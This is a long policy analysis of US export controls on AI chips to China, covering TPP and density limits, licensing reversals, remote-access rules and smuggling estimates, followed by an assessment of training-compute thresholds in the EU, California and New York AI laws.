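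Large numbers of restricted chips reached China despite the controls, and Chinese companies rented many more abroad. By December 2026, the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best public American models. Chinese companies still had much less computing power, so people disagree about whether the controls are working.

### The first limits and the chips built to fit them

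The rule of October 7, 2022 required a license for chips that both had a speed score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Exporters calculated the speed score by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handled. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the data-exchange limit was meant to separate AI chips from those in gaming computers. Nvidia's A100, then the standard AI chip, scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

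Because the rule applied only to chips that reached both limits, Nvidia had to change only one feature to comply. By November 2022 it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the rate at which it exchanged data with other chips cut to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it cut the same rate on its next chip, the H100, from 900 to 400 and called this version the H800. Both versions performed AI calculations as fast as the originals.

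The slower connections between H800 chips made training harder, but engineers could work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in late 2024. According to its technical report, it set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes earlier experiments and is much less than the chips cost to buy.

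### Total processing performance and performance density

A year later BIS dropped the limit on data exchange. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023, rated chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what an AI chip does. It counts as two operations, hence the 2. An H100 can do 494.5 trillion of them a second on 16-bit numbers, and the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after this revision, can do 74 trillion:

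H100: 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824

H20: 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368

Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers gives almost the same result for each chip, because the chip does about twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Where the results differ, the highest one counts.

A limit on TPP alone would have been easy to get around. A manufacturer could make small chips that were each below the limit, and a buyer could join several of them in one package. BIS therefore added a second measure:

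performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters

For chips that companies designed or marketed for data centers, the two measures worked together like this:

| TPP | Performance density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which could require a license |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which could require a license |

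The A800 and H800 both had a TPP above 4,800, so the new rule ended their sale. No line of the table covered the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 was just under 2,400, so only the lines that start at 1,600 could apply to it, and those covered only chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 had an area of 814 square millimeters, which gave it a density of 2.9. A chip with that TPP has to be larger than 740 square millimeters to stay under 3.2, and that is close to the largest size that production machines can print. The density rule therefore made Nvidia use a lot of silicon for a slow chip, but Nvidia could charge enough to make that worthwhile.

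| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 4.8 |

The measures did not include memory speed, which is shown in the last column. When a model generates text, the chip has to reread the model's weights from memory for each new word or part of a word, so memory speed often determines how fast it can go. The H20 had 15 percent of the H100's TPP but 19 percent faster memory, which made it poor for training but good for running finished models. MTOPS, the measure used for exported computers in the 1990s, did not include memory speed either.

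### The diffusion rule

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control where AI chips went worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) left exports to 18 close allies mostly unrestricted and kept the ban on China and other countries under US arms embargoes. All other countries were given quotas. A typical country could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 790 million through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, and companies that accepted security conditions could get more. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not count toward the quota. The rule also required licenses to export the unpublished weights of the most advanced AI models.

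Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Nvidia and Oracle campaigned against it, and some governments in the quota group objected to being included. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement.

The replacement took a year and a half. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes uncertainty in the meantime about which parts still applied. The diffusion rule had absorbed some older requirements, and the announcement did not make clear what would happen to them.

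### From the H20 ban to H200 sales

Meanwhile, the administration reversed itself on direct sales. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China because of the chip's memory speed and data exchange rate, which TPP does not measure. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. In July its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, and a few days later the company said officials had assured it that they would grant the licenses.

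Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. This argument has some merit, because developers who write software for Nvidia chips have a reason to stay with them, and every H20 a Chinese company buys is one fewer sale for Huawei, the leading Chinese AI chip company. But Beijing recognized this too and discouraged companies from buying H20s, so sales stayed small.

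Trump went further in December 2025 and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published that January, put this into effect. BIS had presumed it would deny licenses for such chips. It would now consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second, provided they were already on sale in the United States. The H200 qualified, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which start at a TPP of about 36,000, did not.

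Exporters also had to limit a product's sales to China to half of its sales in the United States and have an independent American laboratory test the chips first.

An H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of an H20, so it would be hard to find a technical reason for banning the H20 in April and allowing the H200 in December. No Chinese factory was making chips as good as the H200 in quantity, which weakens the argument that the H200 was safely behind because American companies had moved on to Blackwell. That argument resembles the practice of officials in the 1990s, who raised the limits on computers as newer ones went on sale.

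### Chinese-owned companies abroad

On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance on a license requirement that the diffusion rule had absorbed. Companies headquartered in China, or with a parent company there, needed a license for advanced chips wherever they operated. Without a license, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could not order chips that its parent was not allowed to buy.

Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) traces this test to November 2023. The diffusion rule moved the test to a different part of the regulations, so when the administration stopped enforcing that rule, companies could argue that the test no longer applied either. After a year in which the requirement's status was unclear, BIS told companies that the test had applied all along. But data centers that had received such chips without a license could keep using them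 "until further notice".

The test also did not apply to a non-Chinese company that bought chips and rented them to Chinese customers. BIS had concluded in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated that view in 2014. Data centers could therefore rent chips to customers who could not legally have imported them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

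This opinion made sense in 2009, when few people rented a supercomputer to build something strategically important. It became a large loophole once AI companies routinely trained models in data centers they did not own. The Wall Street Journal reported that in early 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Kuala Lumpur with 60 hard drives full of training data and used about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips.

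### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, meaning it took effect before the public could comment. BIS released it in mid-November, and it came into force on November 19. It made two main changes.

The first covers rented computing power. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center if it knows that the data center will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies based in China, Macau or countries under US arms embargoes, or to companies with parents in those places. The restriction applies to data centers "wherever located", a point that press summaries have blurred. Johnson described it as covering data centers in arms-embargoed countries.

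The BIS license requirement applies when chips are moved and when a data center changes how it uses them. An operator that bought chips for local customers needs a license once it rents enough of them to a Chinese company. BIS did not simply declare that renting out a chip is an export, as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) put it.

"Significant" means an aggregate TPP above 12 million, which is 759 H100s or about 334 of Nvidia's B200s. At 30 percent of full speed, 759 H100s would take about 17 months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for AI models. So the limit is fairly strict for training. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a total TPP of 32 million, and the 300 servers in Malaysia would have had about 38 million if each contained eight H100s.

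The rule counts linked data centers as one, to stop operators from dividing a cluster on paper. But a Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. It would have trouble training one large model on them, because chips at different sites could not exchange data quickly enough. It could, however, run a finished model for customers at every site. This fits a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported by AIAIAI.FYI, that Chinese developers will train models at home and run them overseas.

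BIS also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that people see online, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat. That may be right, but the exemption will depend on data centers knowing what their customers run, and on customers telling them the truth.

The second change requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. The American companies may well be easier to supervise, but a local competitor has good reason to see the exemption as protection for American business.

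Data centers already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions", which would deter only companies that want more American chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so operators may challenge them in court. The rule also formally repealed the diffusion rule. The comment period closes on January 19, 2027, and BIS may change the 12 million limit or how it adds up linked sites.

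Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, as *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) pointed out two weeks after the rule took effect. No chip leaves the country, so there is no export to license.

### How much got through

Prosecutors have proved that people smuggle AI chips, but not how many chips they smuggle. In the clearest case, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty to a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) uses press reports and other scattered evidence to estimate that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. The range is probably more informative than the middle figure because it shows how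 uncertain the estimate is.

Nanos and his colleagues at SemiAnalysis compared Taiwanese and Chinese trade statistics. Taiwan, where most AI servers come from, records the country to which it ships goods, while China records the country that made them. A server that goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore appears in Taiwan's figures as an export to Malaysia and in China's as an import from Taiwan. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports exporting to China.

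Much of that gap reflects legal trade, because the same trade category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues therefore used prices to identify AI servers. Servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, and only AI servers cost that much. They estimated that these servers were worth at least about $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be about 220,000 chips.

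The method is clever and uses public data, but a high average price cannot be used to determine which chips the servers contained or whether they were licensed. Licensed H200s became another possible explanation for high prices in 2026, but they were supposed to pass through the United States for testing, so they do not easily account for expensive servers arriving from Malaysia.

SemiAnalysis gives a larger estimate, based on its private data, of more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China. An H100 in a cluster draws about 1.25 kilowatts, so this would equal about 1.2 million H100s, or fewer of the newer chips, which each draw more power. Outsiders can't check the figure, and the firm sells the data behind it.

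Some of the most valuable chips to evade the controls were made to order for front companies. In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a piece of silicon made by TSMC, which had been barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC had made it for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that denied any business relationship with Huawei. Huawei obtained more than two million of these pieces, according to later estimates, and uses two in each 910C processor. In January 2025 BIS told factories to presume that advanced chips ordered by unfamiliar designers were restricted AI chips. The November 2026 rule removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption.

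Other purchases were legal because buyers made them before the controls applied. DeepSeek's parent company had collected about 10,000 A100s before the 2022 rule. According to the Financial Times, four Chinese internet companies had $5 billion of A800s and other Nvidia chips on order in August 2023, two months before BIS banned them. Chinese chipmakers also bought production equipment early, and China accounted for about half of ASML's machine sales in early 2024. Each announcement or rumor of a rule gave buyers a reason to order early, so the controls brought some sales forward.

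Chinese factories have also learned to make fairly advanced chips with the machines they already had. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. The 2022 rule was meant to keep China from making chips of that generation. SMIC made them with older deep ultraviolet machines, though it ruined more chips in the process.

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, gets around chip controls. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September, three US security agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

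Nobody has a good estimate of how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who considered it the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. It is common and not itself illegal, though it can break a provider's terms of use. Even when permitted, it poses a problem for chip controls, because training the student model takes only a fraction of the compute used to develop the teacher.

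### Lobbying, payments and bargaining

Nvidia, which sells the restricted chips, has lobbied against almost every tightening of the rules. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for stricter controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), and his company competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back. These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, but officials have had to choose between well-informed companies that all stand to gain from their own advice.

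The US government then gained a financial interest in chip sales to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales there. Nvidia told investors that officials had "expressed an expectation" of the money but had published no regulation requiring it. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law bars fees for license applications. For the H200, the administration raised the share to 25 percent and collected it as an import tariff when the chips entered the United States for testing, which looked less like an export tax.

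These payments give the government a financial incentive to approve licenses. If Nvidia sold $10 billion worth of H200s to China, the government would receive $2.5 billion, about 13 times BIS's 2024 budget, whereas it would receive nothing if it refused the licenses. In older programs, regulatory capture usually meant that an agency gave way to companies. Here the government can make money by relaxing its own rule, regardless of what companies ask for.

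The administration has also traded controls for concessions from China. Lutnick said the H20's return was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. In September 2025, BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, which would have made front companies much less useful. China responded with broad limits on rare-earth exports. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met that October, both sides backed down, and BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the ownership rule until November 9, 2026.

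A government can reasonably give up a control to get something it values more. But buyers have less reason to comply with a rule they think may be gone by the next summit, and allies asked to pass similar rules will wonder how long the American ones will last.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the November 2026 rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Treasury secretary has also led trade talks with China, so an agency involved in those talks was now drafting the controls.

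### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed is a Singapore data center company that bought Nvidia chips. The Commerce and Justice departments have said they began investigating it in 2024 over possible export violations.

Most of the rest is allegation. Ma (2026) lists the open inquiries in *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO*. The Justice Department is examining whether entities linked to Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro servers into China. California's attorney general is investigating whether Nvidia or its chief executive enabled China to get advanced chips, and the Securities and Exchange Commission is looking at what Nvidia told investors. Three House committees and Nvidia's own board are also investigating. None of them has published a finding against Jensen Huang or Nvidia.

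The New York Times reported that Alice Huang was in contact with an official of China's main spy agency from the spring of 2025 until the fall of 2026. Beijing rejects the allegations, and Trump has cast doubt on whether she worked for Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that Huang left the company in August 2025. The Information alleged in a headline that the pair's ties enabled more than $7 billion in chip sales to China.

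*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese customers remote access to American chips. Even if investigators confirm this, it may not all have been illegal, because before November 2026 a company that was not Chinese-owned could generally sell such access without a license. Shipping the servers on to China would have been a violation, and so would supplying them without a license to a company whose ultimate parent was Chinese. The legality of Megaspeed's conduct therefore depends on its ownership as much as on who used its chips.

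The scandal quickly affected policy. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November rule the first policy response to it, although officials had long been preparing a rule on rented chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised BIS in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years". Officials had known about the weakness for some time and acted after it became a public embarrassment, as happened with Toshiba's sale of milling machines to the Soviet Union.

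Nvidia had started to act a few days before the resignation. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that by November 9 the company was requiring overseas cloud partners to do at least 51 percent of their business with non-Chinese customers. The black-market price of a rack of B300s, among Nvidia's best chips, had risen to $2.8 million. After the rule came out, banks froze loans for some data centers with Chinese tenants, and SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or operators had delayed or canceled. The price and the cancellations suggest that smugglers and landlords could not easily replace the lost supply.

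### Compute, chip output and models

The best evidence that the controls have an effect is the difference in computing power between the United States and China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) collected public data on large AI clusters and found about 75 percent of their total performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. The data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners have good reasons not to disclose theirs. Still, they would have to be hiding a great deal to close a five-to-one gap. American companies were also spending much more on data centers, so the gap cannot be due to the controls alone.

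Estimates of Chinese chip production vary even more. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis estimated around 800,000, including chips that used Huawei's stock of TSMC silicon. A 910C has about four-fifths the TPP of an H100, so the two estimates equal roughly 160,000 and 650,000 H100s if all the chips were 910Cs. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire (2025) calculated that Huawei's output would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia was improving faster. McGuire favors the controls, but the projected decline seems right as long as SMIC lacks better machines and Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need.

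The gap in what American and Chinese models can do is much smaller than the five-to-one difference in compute would suggest. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) used benchmark scores to place China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity skills. Both compare models that anyone can download with closed models on public sale. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between the two countries' best systems is probably larger.

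One answer from defenders of the controls is that catching up costs less than leading, because a developer who knows that something works can skip the failed experiments, read the published methods and distill the leader's model. Chip controls do little to prevent any of this. Amodei made a version of this argument about DeepSeek's V3, which he thought was roughly as good as American models seven to ten months older and cheaper by about the amount expected from normal progress.

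In *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere*, Heim (2025) puts more weight on what happens after training. A country with five times the compute can serve five times as many users with a model of the same size, or run five times as many AI agents on research and software. Benchmarks don't measure this advantage because they test only one copy of a model. Chinese companies have felt the shortage of compute. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his problem was never money but the ban on advanced chips, and in February 2025 the company temporarily stopped selling new credit to software developers because it had run out of server capacity.

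Controls also work slowly. Much of the hardware behind Chinese models up to 2025, including DeepSeek's H800s, was legal when its buyers ordered it, so those models are weak evidence of what the 2023 rule achieved. And when the leaders speed up, the same gap in capability amounts to fewer months. If American models now improve twice as fast as before, a developer three months behind today lacks as much capability as a developer six months behind did before.

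These are good arguments, but together they could be used to explain away any result. Defenders who accept a three-month gap as consistent with success should say what result would count as failure. The most useful test would compare the total compute Chinese companies can use, at home and abroad, with the total American companies can use. If the ratio moved steadily toward one while the rules stayed in force, the controls would be failing even by their defenders' standards. Smuggled and rented chips count toward the Chinese total as much as Huawei's chips do, so the dispute over how much compute leaked is important.

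Critics such as Jensen Huang think the controls are strengthening the competitors they were supposed to hold back. Huang says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips fell from 95 percent in 2021 to about 50 percent in early 2025, and it has fallen further since. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, had revenue of 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, more than forty times the figure a year earlier. This resembles Samsung's gains after the 1986 agreement, except that controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how much Cambricon and Huawei can produce.

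## Legal thresholds based on training compute

Export controls limit who can buy AI chips, while several newer laws regulate what developers do with the chips. Most of these laws apply to developers that use more than a set number of operations to train a model. The threshold is 10^26 operations in California, New York and Illinois, and 10^25 in the European Union. A developer above the threshold can still train and sell its model but has to assess the risks and disclose information about them.

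The threshold of 10^26 operations dates from 2023, when no known model had reached it. By December 2026, Anthropic was releasing some of the world's most capable models, and their training compute was still below the threshold.

### The thresholds and what they trigger

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 (Heim 2024, *(Training) Compute Thresholds*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A month later xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26.

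| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Notify the government, share test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | Duties began August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish safety information, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
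| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish safety information, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Similar, plus outside audits | Starts in 2027 |

The EU threshold only creates a presumption. A developer above it can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and regulators can designate smaller models case by case, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* explains. The American state laws lack this flexibility, but they reserve their strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a plan for preventing catastrophes. New York defines a catastrophe as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

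New York opened its registration website for large AI developers on November 10, 2026, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)). The maximum first fine would be only 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, so the law relies mainly on companies wanting to protect their reputations.

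CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared these laws with earlier bills and found that the strictest proposals had failed, while those close to existing industry practice had passed. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress adopt the state laws' approach nationally and then stop states from passing their own laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). A bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, also uses the 10^26 threshold. If Congress passed it and blocked state laws, only Congress could update an outdated threshold, unless it gave an agency that power.

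### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are essentially a model's weights, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so only that fraction counts.

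DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That figure is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800 chips, which can each do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At full speed, they would have done about 10^25 operations in that time. To match the lower figure, they would have had to average a third of their rated speed, which is normal for training.

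Deciding which computing to count is harder. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that no agreed standard exists and that published estimates usually cover only the final run of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. EU law also counts later training and computing used to generate artificial training data. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its successes. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, its model would exceed California's threshold, but a typical published estimate would put it below because it would count only the pretraining.

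### The case for counting operations

Heim's main argument is that a government can apply a compute threshold before a model exists, when nobody can yet test its abilities. Large training runs cost so much that developers plan them in detail, so they know roughly how many operations a run will take before it starts. A government can therefore use the threshold to require precautions during training, such as protecting the model from theft.

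Measuring training compute also takes little extra work, because developers already have the figures. A cloud company can check them against its own records without seeing the developer's data or model design. A developer that cuts its compute to stay below the threshold will usually get a weaker model, unless it has also found a better training method.

Small developers fall below the thresholds because large training runs are expensive. If an H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, the price Heim assumes, and runs at 30 percent of full speed, 10^26 operations cost about $170 million and 10^25 cost about $17 million. Few university laboratories could afford even the cheaper run.

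*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that developers cannot always predict what a larger model can do. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, but performance rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 training operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests are scored. Even so, a regulator who can't predict which abilities will appear has a reason to look at every very large model.

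Both Heim and the article treat the threshold as a filter that selects models for closer examination. Filtering demands much less of a threshold than export control does. When officials set an export threshold too high, a weapons laboratory could buy a computer that the seller might never get back. When a training-compute threshold is too low, the developer of a harmless model has to write some reports. Setting it too high is more serious because regulators may miss a dangerous model, but they can still investigate that model later if the law gives them the power. A rough measure can therefore be good enough for choosing which models to examine, even if it would be a poor basis for denying anyone a product.

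California's SB 53 is explicitly meant to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of the law, describes it as letting companies design their own safety practices and giving government bodies the means to check their claims. The study lists which companies to cover among the questions California still has to work out.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly developers are learning to do more with the same compute. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, then fitted this equation:

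capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b reflects the quality of the training methods. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, every year.

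| Time | Operations needed for the same capability | Cost at $1.80 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | $170 million |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | $28 million |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | $4.7 million |

At this rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would drop below the EU threshold in about 15 months.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got anything from no improvement to a fiftyfold one, depending on which of Meta's model families they used, and they could not explain why the newest family gave such a high figure. Another complication, discussed in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), is that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a technique saves almost nothing at 10^20 operations but makes training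 four times as efficient at 10^25. A small developer might then benefit much less than the average suggests.

Earlier evidence suggested slower progress. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match a well-known image-recognition program halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes almost four and a half years. A legislator who relied on that study could reasonably have expected a threshold to last for several years.

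Anthropic's own figures suggest that a threshold of 10^26 operations is already too high to catch many leading models. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan 2026). The count includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026). In early 2025, Anthropic told the blogger Simon Willison that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the threshold but that future models would be much bigger (Willison 2025).

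One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have passed 10^26. If so, the state laws require the company to publish a safety plan. But the duties that apply to each model above the threshold, such as publishing a report on it, would not cover the company's other models, however capable they are. The EU threshold is ten times lower and would cover many of them.

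At the same time, the number of models above the threshold is growing. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites Epoch AI's projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. That projection may be too high, since Kaplan also said public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically overstated it. But some models above the threshold will be unremarkable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find xAI's Grok 4 much better than smaller models, even though xAI had pretrained it on more data than any other model.

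### Later training and heavier use

Even if training methods stopped improving, a model's capability could still rise without much change in its official training compute, for example through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the companies measured text prediction on different data and that the index scores came from different test settings.

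California counts the operations used in reinforcement learning, but that only helps if there are enough of them to push a model over the threshold. A developer can also start from another developer's model. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, addressed this by treating a model as new if a developer fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. New York's law originally covered models distilled from larger ones, but Maldonado notes that legislators removed that provision in March 2026 to match California's wording.

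Users can also get better results by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or about 7.4 × 10^10 operations for DeepSeek's V3, so a 500-token answer takes 3.7 × 10^13. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as many operations and may solve a much harder problem, but its training compute remains 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The customer often decides how much reasoning to pay for long after the developer has worked out whether the law applies. Buyers of exported computers similarly got around a threshold by linking their machines after delivery.

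Adding the compute used to run a model to the legal count would not solve this. That total mostly measures popularity, so a homework helper with 100 million users would far outrank a model that a few people were using to plan a cyberattack. Counting the operations used for each answer would be more relevant, but someone would have to monitor what customers ran, and people who download a model can run it on their own chips.

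### Letting regulators change the number

The simplest fix is to let officials revise the threshold. The EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to do so and lists better algorithms as a reason. An early version of California's SB 53 gave the state's attorney general power to adjust which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists the removal among changes made to address opponents' concerns. The state's Department of Technology now recommends changes every year, but only the legislature can make them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests a compromise in which legislators write a broad definition and an agency issues a more technical one that it can update.

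The computer export rules show that the power to revise a threshold does not ensure good revisions. Each time officials raised the limit, they relied heavily on what manufacturers planned to sell. A regulator of AI models would also depend on companies for information, because developers rarely publish their training compute. Those companies have a reason to support a higher threshold, but better training methods are a reason to lower it, because they can produce equally capable models with less compute.

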